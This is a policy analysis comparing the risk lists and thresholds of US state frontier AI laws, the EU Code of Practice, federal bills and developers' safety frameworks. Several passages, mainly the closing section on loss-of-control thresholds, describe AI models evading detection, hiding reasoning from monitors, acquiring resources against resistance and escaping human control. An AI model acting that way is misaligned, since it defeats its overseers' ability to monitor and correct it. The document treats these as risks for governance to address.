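Gradual harm is one risk that the lists leave to developers. If a companion chatbot deepened the depression of many teenage users over two years and 70 of them died by suicide, the deaths would exceed the harm floor but would not have arisen from a single incident. The broader wording in California's July 2025 draft, "scheme, or course of conduct", might not have covered them either, because a product that is bad for its users is not obviously a scheme. The model would also satisfy none of the prongs.

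Harm spread over many incidents can also fall outside the definition, even when each incident is a listed crime. In the eight-month fraud, for example, the developer could argue that no single theft came near the definition's minimum.

The floor also leaves out any harm that is neither injury nor property damage. A tax office's model that wrongly labeled 250,000 families as fraudsters because of their surnames would violate their rights without injuring anyone or damaging property. Severe psychological harm might count as "serious injury", but it would have to come from a single incident that satisfies a prong.

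A developer can still write about these dangers in its framework. But the statutes define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a voluntary chapter on mental health is arguably not part of the document the developer must follow. If so, the developer could drop the chapter without publishing a justification. Other laws, such as consumer protection and discrimination laws, apply either way.

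### The Code's search for other risks

Appendix 1.1 of Samwald and colleagues' safety chapter lists five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they search for risks. Some examples, such as threats to critical infrastructure and to democratic processes, are close to the four specified risks. Others, such as the welfare of animals and other non-humans, are unlike anything in the American statutes.

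The table applies the American definition to an invented case for six of the examples.

| Example in the Code | Case | Why the American definition misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A company uses a model to infer the illnesses of 10 million people from their public posts | There is no injury or property damage |
| Economic security | AI agents undercut thousands of small firms, which close over five years | The harm is gradual, and lawful competition satisfies no prong |
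| Concentration of power | A president replaces officials who might refuse unlawful orders with AI agents | There is no injury or property damage, and the agents obey their user |
| The environment | A model helps a company hide dumping that poisons a river over ten years | The harm is gradual, and the company is in charge |
| Critical infrastructure | A model balancing a power grid malfunctions, and 80 people die in the blackout | The deaths exceed the floor, but a malfunction probably satisfies no prong |
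| Child sexual abuse material | A user has a model produce sexual images of children | The user is in charge, and the crime is not on the list |

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory starts by listing risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It must take into account what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It then examines each risk's nature and sources and decides which risks are systemic. Only the systemic risks go on to scenarios, testing and a decision on whether they are acceptable. The instruction to "draw upon" the examples also does not expressly require a signatory to put every one on its starting list.

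Appendix 1.2 guides the decision with three essential characteristics, which are the conditions in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and spread at scale. It also lists six contributing characteristics: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm. On the most natural reading, a contributing characteristic strengthens the case that a risk is systemic but cannot replace an essential one.

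### Applying the test to two examples

Suppose the invented company licenses its model to a maker of recruitment software, and the model gives lower scores to applicants who write in a regional dialect. The software screens three million applications a year for 1,400 employers. This discrimination meets the condition about the EU market because of its reach and its effect on applicants' fundamental rights. It also spreads across the value chain, from the model through the recruitment software to the employers.

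Showing that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities is harder. The company could point out that much simpler software can also reject people unfairly. A critic could answer that only an advanced model can conduct whole interviews, which gives its bias far more influence over who gets the job. There is also some evidence that bias can grow with scale. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025), a paper from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites research in which larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English even as they understood it better. That makes the risk capability-dependent, which is a contributing characteristic, but doesn't prove that it is specific to the most advanced models.

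Child sexual abuse material fails the same condition more clearly. If older models that anyone can download produce such images just as well, the danger is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It might easily meet the other two conditions, because it violates children's fundamental rights and a model built into hundreds of image apps could spread it widely. The harm is also hard to reverse, since victims may never be able to remove the images. A signatory could still conclude in good faith that this material, though a terrible crime, is not a systemic risk.

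In both cases, the answer depends on how the signatory describes the risk. Biased hiring software is an old problem, but a signatory could describe the risk more narrowly as biased interviews conducted entirely by AI, which is a new one. Similarly, if only the newest models could produce realistic abuse videos, a signatory that assessed videos separately from still images might reach a different conclusion about the videos. The Code does not specify how narrowly to define a risk before testing it.

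### How the Code's list changed

Discrimination was on the main list until the third of the Code's three drafts.

| Version | Main list | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research now part of loss of oversight | On the main list, if large-scale and illegal |
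| Third draft, March 2025 | The four risks in the final Code | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | An example for the open search |

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) listed the six types of risk in the Code's first draft. Some critics wanted a broader list, and CDT (2024) asked the drafters to expand the entry on discrimination and called the qualifier "large-scale" unnecessary. In its official survey on the draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office invited participants to suggest additions to the main list and asked how the Code should treat child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

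The second draft, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, left those images off the main list and put them, along with privacy, among further risks that signatories had to consider. It also narrowed the treatment of false information. According to *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025), the first draft treated large-scale disinformation and misinformation as systemic risks, while the second referred to large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. A model that spreads false beliefs by accident fits the earlier wording better.

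The largest change came in the third draft, which moved discrimination off the main list and described risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes as "for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". CDT explained that signatories now had to consider these risks only where they were reasonably foreseeable, and to select them for further assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. The draft also made abuse images and privacy optional. Neither had ever been on the main list, but signatories had previously been required to consider them.

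The change mattered in practice because the third draft required signatories to define risk tiers for every risk on the main list, including a tier they would treat as unacceptable. CDT welcomed those tiers as red lines but objected that there would be none for fundamental rights.

### The case against the change, and the replies

Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission on 25 March 2025 that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention", as Meyer reported. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. Civil society groups and academics followed with *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter signed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, among others. It answered three arguments made by supporters of the third draft.

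The legal argument was that a systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities, and most risks to fundamental rights do not. The letter replied that the Act lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk based on its impact as well as its capabilities. CDT added that an advanced model may underlie many applications, so it can amplify an old harm on a scale weaker models never reached.

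The drafters' reading of the definition is better. The Act requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and its reference to reach explains how the impact can become significant. The provision the letter cites determines which models the rules cover, not which of their risks are systemic. But the drafters' reading doesn't justify assuming that risks to fundamental rights usually fall outside the definition. The definition expressly mentions fundamental rights, and the recruitment example could meet all three conditions if the signatory described the risk carefully.

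Supporters of the third draft also argued that these harms were, in the draft's words, "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". An industry paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, had asked for the list to contain risks that developers can effectively mitigate "at the model level", to avoid confusion between developers and the companies that build on their models. The German parliament's lobby register published the paper without naming an author.

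That argument has some force in the recruitment case. The software company knows which jobs it is filling and can compare rejection rates between groups, while the model's developer may see none of this. CDT's reply, though, found gaps in each of the other laws:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a company to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. A bias inside someone else's model may be beyond its reach.
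- The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- The EU's data protection law can apply to a model, but regulators decide case by case whether it does.

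The third draft made the first gap worse because it did not require developers to tell their business customers what they had done to detect bias in training data. The recruitment company would then be responsible for a problem it could neither see nor fix. CDT's case is stronger here than on the definition. The developer is sometimes the only company able to correct the fault, though that doesn't mean every such risk belongs on the main list.

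The remaining argument was that the Code would be easier to follow if it resembled the safety frameworks many companies already had. The civil society letter said in response that only one of the industry frameworks the drafters had cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A list modelled on existing frameworks would therefore have the same omissions.

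Campaigners also suspected that lobbying explained the change. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The group and its partner LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, according to Euronews. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the drafters held separate workshops for AI providers. It also lists meetings with member states and the European Parliament, and a survey on the second draft that received 336 submissions. This evidence shows that companies had good access to the drafters, but not that they caused the change to the list. Benifei told Meyer that he thought American political pressure might have played a part.

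### What the final text restored

The final Code partly reversed the change. It gives discrimination, privacy and abuse images as examples that signatories will draw upon, whereas the third draft only offered them for potential consideration. Its definition of harmful manipulation also mentions damage to fundamental rights and democratic processes. But the main list still has only four entries, and any other risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on AI, accepted the result as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation.

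Developers may also have to report harms that they were free not to assess. CDT noted that serious incidents under the AI Act include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the recruitment model caused such a breach, its developer might have to report the incident to the AI Office even though it had decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk. The developer would then have to consider the incident the next time it searched for risks.

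### Whether a signatory has gone beyond the four

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether any signatory has used the open search to identify a fifth systemic risk. The fullest account of a model's risks is in the Model Report, which the public may see only in summary or not at all. CDT criticised the Code's third draft for making secrecy the default in this way.

A company's public framework is useful evidence only if it names a risk clearly outside the Code's four. Thresholds for automated AI research are not conclusive, because a signatory can treat them as part of loss of control. A tier for discrimination or public mental health would be much better evidence. Companies that follow a template may never write such a tier, because METR's example framework lists the same four risks as the Code.

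Signatories also have a reason to stop at the four listed risks. Each additional risk brings more scenarios, more testing and another decision that could delay a release. Independent testing is unlikely to expose an omission, because under the Code outside evaluators test only for the risks a signatory has identified. CDT and the civil society letter both raised this problem with the third draft. The AI Office is better placed to check, since it could ask each signatory which other risks it considered and why it rejected them.

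## Why the American and European lists differ, and what a developer under both must do

In the table below, "named" means an instrument lists the risk as one a developer must address, even if the wording is narrow. "Partly covered" means developers must address some cases of the risk, either under another heading or through the Code's open search.

| Risk | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
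|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattack by a model acting alone | Named | Named | Named | Partly covered |
| Cyberattack by people with a model's help | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone | Named | Named | Named | Partly covered |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named | Named |
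| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Automated AI research and development | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms to rights | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly covered |

The European list is broader overall, but it doesn't cover everything on the American one. A signatory that copied the Code's four risks into its California framework would have no entry for theft by a model acting on its own, such as stealing from a pension fund.

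### Two ways of building a list

The state legislatures first set how large a disaster must be, measured in deaths, injuries and property damage, and then listed three ways a model could cause one. The AI Act starts with what it protects, which is health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A manipulated election harms society even if nobody is hurt and no property is lost, so it fits the European approach but not the American one.

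Discrimination plainly violates a fundamental right, but it is missing from the Code's main list because the drafters applied a second test, which was whether a risk is linked to the most advanced capabilities. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the chairs call this link the "core component" of systemic risk. They also asked the Commission to say that the obligations cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Manipulation fits that test more easily than discrimination, which doesn't need an advanced model.

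### What the drafters and sponsors said

The Code says little about how its drafters chose the four risks. Appendix 1.4 states that the list takes "international approaches" into account, without naming any. The chairs' statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not explain why these four risks were chosen. The drafters cannot have copied the American statutes, because California enacted SB 53 more than two months after the Code appeared. The lists more likely overlap because both sides used some of the same sources, including the companies' own frameworks.

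California's list grew out of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He asked instead for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That request led to the expert working group, whose report emphasised whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. The group's advice to focus on marginal risk helps explain why the statute excludes public information, but not why it omits manipulation.

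Manipulation was already missing from the July 2025 draft of SB 53, so industry lobbying over the final text does not explain the omission either.

New York and Illinois simply followed California. Newsom had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York then aligned its bill with California's law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). Illinois added an audit requirement but kept the same list of risks. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, would have preferred Congress to act. "The states shouldn't be doing this," he said, and he hoped that laws like his would make a federal one more likely. A state that wants its law to serve as a national template has good reason to keep the shared definition.

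### Free speech and other suggested reasons

Some lawyers think the American list is narrow partly because the First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak. The law firm Akerman explains that courts are lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", but often much stricter when it makes the business take a position in a public debate. A federal appeals court found fault with an earlier California law, AB 587, because it compelled social media companies to reveal their opinions on matters such as what counts as misinformation. Akerman infers that the Illinois drafters wrote their bill to survive such a challenge. A list limited to catastrophic risks may be easier to defend because nobody seems to dispute that a company should have a policy on them.

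Under that reasoning, adding manipulation to a state's list would be legally risky. To describe a threshold for manipulation, a company has to say where persuasion ends and distortion begins, and that judgement is contested in cases such as a one-sided campaign about a tobacco tax. A state could reduce the legal risk by requiring only measurements, such as how many people a model convinced of a false polling date.

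The free-speech explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Akerman infers it from the bill's wording, and the remarks it quotes from Didech are about federal action, not speech. Illinois took its definition from California, so Illinois drafters' concerns can't explain the original choice. California had more reason to be cautious, since AB 587 was its own law.

Another possible reason is that American states handle other AI harms, such as deepfakes, in separate laws, so legislators do not need to add them to a statute on catastrophic risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

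Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, tried to combine the two kinds of law. His bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan for their frontier models. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. The White House told the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The White House opposed the whole bill, so the bill's failure is weak evidence that adding child protection was the problem.

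### What one framework would have to contain

Suppose the invented company with the forty practice networks is a large frontier developer, has signed the Code's safety chapter, and sells its model in the EU and all three states. From 2028, a single framework that satisfied the Code and the three states' laws would need at least the following.

| Matter | What the single framework needs | Where the requirement comes from |
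|---|---|---|
| Risks | The Code's four, plus crimes by a model acting alone | Both |
| Thresholds | A measurable tier for each of the four risks that the model has not reached | Code |
| Forecasts | When a model is likely to exceed the highest tier reached so far | Code |
| Testing during development | The points that trigger lighter tests, with reasons | Code |
| Outside influence | Whether and how governments or others affect the decision to proceed | Code |
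| Internal use | Risks from the company's own use, including models that get around oversight | States |
| Standards | How the framework incorporates national, international and industry standards | States |
| Changes | A changelog, and publication of material changes within 30 days with a justification | Code and states |

The company would also have to publish the framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy and hire an auditor for Illinois.

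The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises that the three state laws are similar enough for one compliance programme. Adding the Code to that programme is harder because the developer can no longer rely on the American exemptions. It can't exclude an attack on the grounds that a person was in charge or that the damage would be only $400 million. It also can't exclude help with a nerve agent just because the information is public, although that may shorten the analysis.

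The Code has no specific entry for crimes such as theft, but American law still requires the company to explain how it would manage the risk of an agent stealing $1.3 billion. The company could do this in its section on loss of control, if that section covers an agent misusing access that its user gave it.

The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. For a launch on 1 September 2027, it would have to confirm the framework by 18 August at the latest. The AI Office could then receive its copy on 25 August, a week before the launch.

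Following the Code does not count as compliance with the state laws. Illinois's emergency management agency can accept other rules as "substantially equivalent" if they treat incident reporting and catastrophic risk similarly and require independent audits. But Akerman describes this as a power to recognise federal rules, so a European code would not qualify. A developer could still cite the Code when it describes how it incorporates international standards.

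### Where separate documents are lawful

The company could instead write one framework for the states and another for the EU. The state laws require a framework for catastrophic risks, and the Code requires one for systemic risks. Neither requires the company to combine them.

Companies have a reason to keep their American and European frameworks separate, because they must publish the American one but at most a summary of the European one. If a company puts its manipulation tier only in the European document, the public may see little or nothing of it.

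The risk of enforcement is another reason for developers to leave manipulation out of their American frameworks. The three states can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, and in Illinois the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company promises in its American framework to block political messages above a certain level of persuasiveness, an attorney general might try to enforce that promise. The company could reply that manipulation is outside the definition of catastrophic risk, but it can avoid the argument by making the promise only in Europe.

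Even if a company writes separate American and European frameworks, each must describe what the company actually does. Suppose it promises in the American framework to store a model's weights more securely once the model scores twenty break-ins, and in the European framework to do the same at twenty-five. If the model scores twenty-three, the company must provide the more secure storage under the American framework, even though the European threshold hasn't been reached. If it uses the same weights everywhere, it must protect them according to the stricter promise.

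Safeguards on access are easier to vary by region. The company could filter mass political messaging only for European customers and describe the filter only in the European framework. It would have to be sure that the filter made the risk acceptable under the Code, even though people outside Europe could use the unfiltered model to target European voters. It must also avoid misleading statements in America about the risks that the state laws cover.

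Developers will need only a European document for some models, because the AI Act's compute threshold is lower than the state laws'. For example, the Act would presume that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the state laws would not cover it. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so more models will be subject to both sets of rules if neither threshold changes.

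### Whether the European list becomes the world standard

The argument that the Code will set a world standard depends on training being expensive. CSET pointed out in 2025 that developers have to apply the Code to the model itself, and that they are unlikely to build different models for different jurisdictions to avoid it. If the invented company measures persuasion to comply with the Code, it also learns something about the model that Californians use. But CSET recognised that companies may comply with the AI Act in their own way instead of following the Code, as Meta chose to, and that this is an obstacle to the Code becoming a world standard.

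Developments since then suggest that public commitments may stay separate. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring. MultiState reports that OpenAI endorsed those laws as the basis of a national standard, a strategy the company calls "reverse federalism". The framework shows that a company can address the American requirements in a separate document, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI ignores manipulation in America.

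American lawmakers have also kept to the shorter list. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition after the Code was available, and the leading bill in Congress starts from the same definition.

Developers are therefore more likely to carry the Code's testing practices into other markets than its public commitments. A company has little reason to repeat an expensive persuasion study for each market, or to discard the result when it sells elsewhere. But it gains little from publishing a manipulation threshold in a country whose law doesn't require one. Customers or investors could give it a reason to, but they can't easily demand a threshold they don't know exists.

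### What the federal government names

The executive branch has named one risk, cyberattack. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as "light-touch" and focused on cyber risks. The order told agencies to create a classified process for measuring the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. A model that reaches a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The order also told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with the government before release.

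Under this order, the government sets the threshold instead of the developer. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency specialising in communications and computer security, decides whether a model is covered, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could expand or narrow its review without public notice, so a developer might struggle to predict the threshold.

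Reaching the level triggers few mandatory requirements. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government 30 days to review a covered model but imposes no licensing or pre-clearance. The order's list is much narrower than the states' lists but does not replace them.

An earlier order, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but if the task force got a court to strike down one of the three frontier statutes, that state's list would lose its force, and there is no federal list to replace it.

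### Bills to replace the state lists

The most detailed federal alternative is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' harm floor, their three exclusions and most of their three prongs. It changes the list in ways that look small but could matter:

- It adds a "cyber weapon" to the weapons prong, which has no condition about human oversight. A gang that used a model to write destructive software could fall within the definition while staying in charge throughout.
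- It replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". Mediocre help could then count, if nobody could get it elsewhere.
- It drops the word "supervision" from the prong on autonomous crime. A company would have to show meaningful oversight or intervention to argue that an attack was outside the prong.

The first change would bring the American list closer to the Code's cyber offence category, though the bill does not define "cyber weapon". Finding a flaw in a hospital's network might count as helping to develop such a weapon, but using stolen login details probably would not.

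The second could also narrow the law. The bill keeps the states' exclusion for public information, under which another company's chatbot doesn't count as a public source. But the bill's new phrase in the weapons prong has no such limit, so a developer could argue that dangerous help is "publicly available" because anyone can get it from a rival's model.

The bill would leave manipulation off the list, and developers would still choose their own thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The state laws leave unclear whether developers must set a threshold for each prong. The Under Secretary could probably require that, but would have no express power to add a prong.

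The bill would also require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas the states require a report only if someone died or was injured. The Hugging Face breach would fit the bill's wording much better than it fits California's.

As introduced, the bill would bar new state obligations on most of what the frontier statutes cover. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets, and says that generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors and rules for companies that deploy AI would survive. A state could therefore still act on discrimination by employers who use AI, but would find it much harder to add manipulation to its definition of catastrophic risk.

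An earlier discussion draft by the same two representatives, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year preemption clause. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three frontier laws. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the clause. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

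Trahan's proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave more protective state laws in place, so a state could add manipulation to the risks developers must cover. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. American frontier law would then explicitly address automated AI research, though perhaps as a subject for disclosure and not as a fourth prong.

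A rule that protects only stronger state laws could be hard to apply to definitions. California's wording is narrower than the bill's on cyber weapons but arguably stricter on rival chatbots. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the bill and the California law as a whole or phrase by phrase, and Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question who that would be.

As of early December 2026, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, and Obernolte had not agreed to it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers while Trump remains president, which makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes.

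## How developers' published frameworks match the legal lists

Congress has not settled on a list of risk domains, but developers have already had to write frameworks to comply with California's law and the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy and a separate document for regulators. A risk domain can therefore appear in a company's document for regulators but not in its voluntary policy.

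| Developer | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (for SB 53 and the Code) | 28 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (for SB 53 and other rules) | December 2025, with manipulation added by July 2026 |
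| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, spring 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (for SB 53) | 30 December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 |

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that it would rewrite its safety rules. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a new version of either document. The only change ConductAtlas (2026) detected on the Frontier Governance Framework's web page between 21 July and 11 August was a link to a different news article.

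### Documents written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office under the Code. It makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for following the Code, which confirms that the company has taken on the safety chapter. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

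Under California's SB 53, the public document is the framework, so anything missing from it is missing from the framework. Under the EU Code of Practice, the AI Office may have a fuller version that fills the gap.

OpenAI combined the two legal lists by starting with the Code's four risks. It described weapons and cyberattack in nearly the Code's own words, and put the American list's murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model under loss of control. But its tiers for loss of control measure how independently a model works and how well it hides what it is doing. The example closest to theft, in the top tier, is a model that can "acquire resources" while others try to stop it. The agent that takes $1.3 billion from a pension fund would fall within a named risk but would not clearly match any tier.

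OpenAI also restated the American harm floor slightly more narrowly, as more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage, leaving out serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and blinded 60 would exceed the statutory floor but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of severe harm, so its framework may still cover such an attack.

Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary documents more clearly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, giving existential threats as an example, and the company leaves SB 53's definition to its compliance framework. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish an SB 53 compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

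xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and states that it complies with SB 53. It covers two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

### Thresholds for weapons

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two general levels. A model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one at the Critical level could create unprecedented new pathways, according to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one. Tiers 2 and 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework closely follow these two levels.

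Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-1 and CB-2. They resemble OpenAI's tiers, but the higher ones differ considerably.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
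| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | The model can replace one of the world's few leading specialists in a well-funded team's effort to create a new weapon with consequences at least as severe as those of COVID-19 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure a model's help against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a company from arguing that its model adds nothing because a rival's chatbot is just as helpful. The American exclusion for public information has a similar effect.

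A dangerous case can fall between Anthropic's two thresholds. Suppose a model helps a trained microbiologist design a new pathogen that could kill 5,000 people. The lower threshold concerns known weapons and people with only basic training, while the higher one requires harm on the scale of a pandemic. Because 5,000 deaths is far above the American harm floor, Anthropic would have to address this case in its compliance framework even if neither threshold in its voluntary policy applied.

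The largest gap is in radiological and nuclear weapons, which all four instruments list. OpenAI mentions them too, but its tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, citing the scarce material and classified information that make nuclear weapons hard to build and to test for. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only chemical and biological weapons. Even METR's example framework, which is based on the Code, leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its tier, on the grounds that radiological weapons would cause relatively few deaths and that AI could not overcome the difficulty of acquiring nuclear material.

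These reasons are convincing for nuclear weapons but not for radiological ones. Someone who spreads radioactive material stolen from a hospital doesn't need fissile material or classified designs. METR's point about deaths also fits the American laws poorly, because the harm floor in those laws counts serious injuries and property damage as well. A device that killed four people but contaminated a financial district could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer might still conclude that its model adds little to that danger, but it would need to explain why.

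### Thresholds for cyberattack

OpenAI's Tier 2 for cyber offence covers a model that substantially helps small organisations by removing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Tier 3 covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also covers one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

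Together, the tiers cover both legal versions of the risk. Tier 2 includes helping human attackers, which the Code mainly addresses, and Tier 3 describes a model attacking by itself, as in the American definition.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are much less specific than the invented company's threshold of twenty break-ins. If that company's model broke into twenty-three of forty practice networks, someone applying OpenAI's wording would still have to decide whether those networks were reasonably hardened. OpenAI does set performance levels for its tests in advance, but it doesn't publish them in the framework, and it bases the final decision on "holistic judgment". In April 2025, the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* singled out the cyber thresholds as a concern and criticised OpenAI for not stating how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

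OpenAI may also need a fourth tier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. In September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. The highest tier in OpenAI's public framework is Tier 3, whose wording matches the Critical level. The public framework therefore lacks a tier that has not yet been reached, which the Code requires, although the AI Office may have a version with a higher tier.

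Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company tests its models' hacking ability and restricts some uses, but it sets formal tiers for cyberattacks only in its compliance framework.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that some developers' frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse from unintended hazards caused by a model's hacking ability. The forum is an industry body that Anthropic helped found, so its review is not independent. The review also found that many frameworks look for abilities that would tip the balance in attackers' favour. Whether a model reaches such a threshold depends on defenders as well as on the model. If hospitals improved their security as quickly as models improved at hacking, a much more capable model might still not reach it.

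### Thresholds for loss of control

A model reaches OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control when it both has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including tests that monitor its written reasoning. At Tier 3, the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and hides its behaviour so well that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

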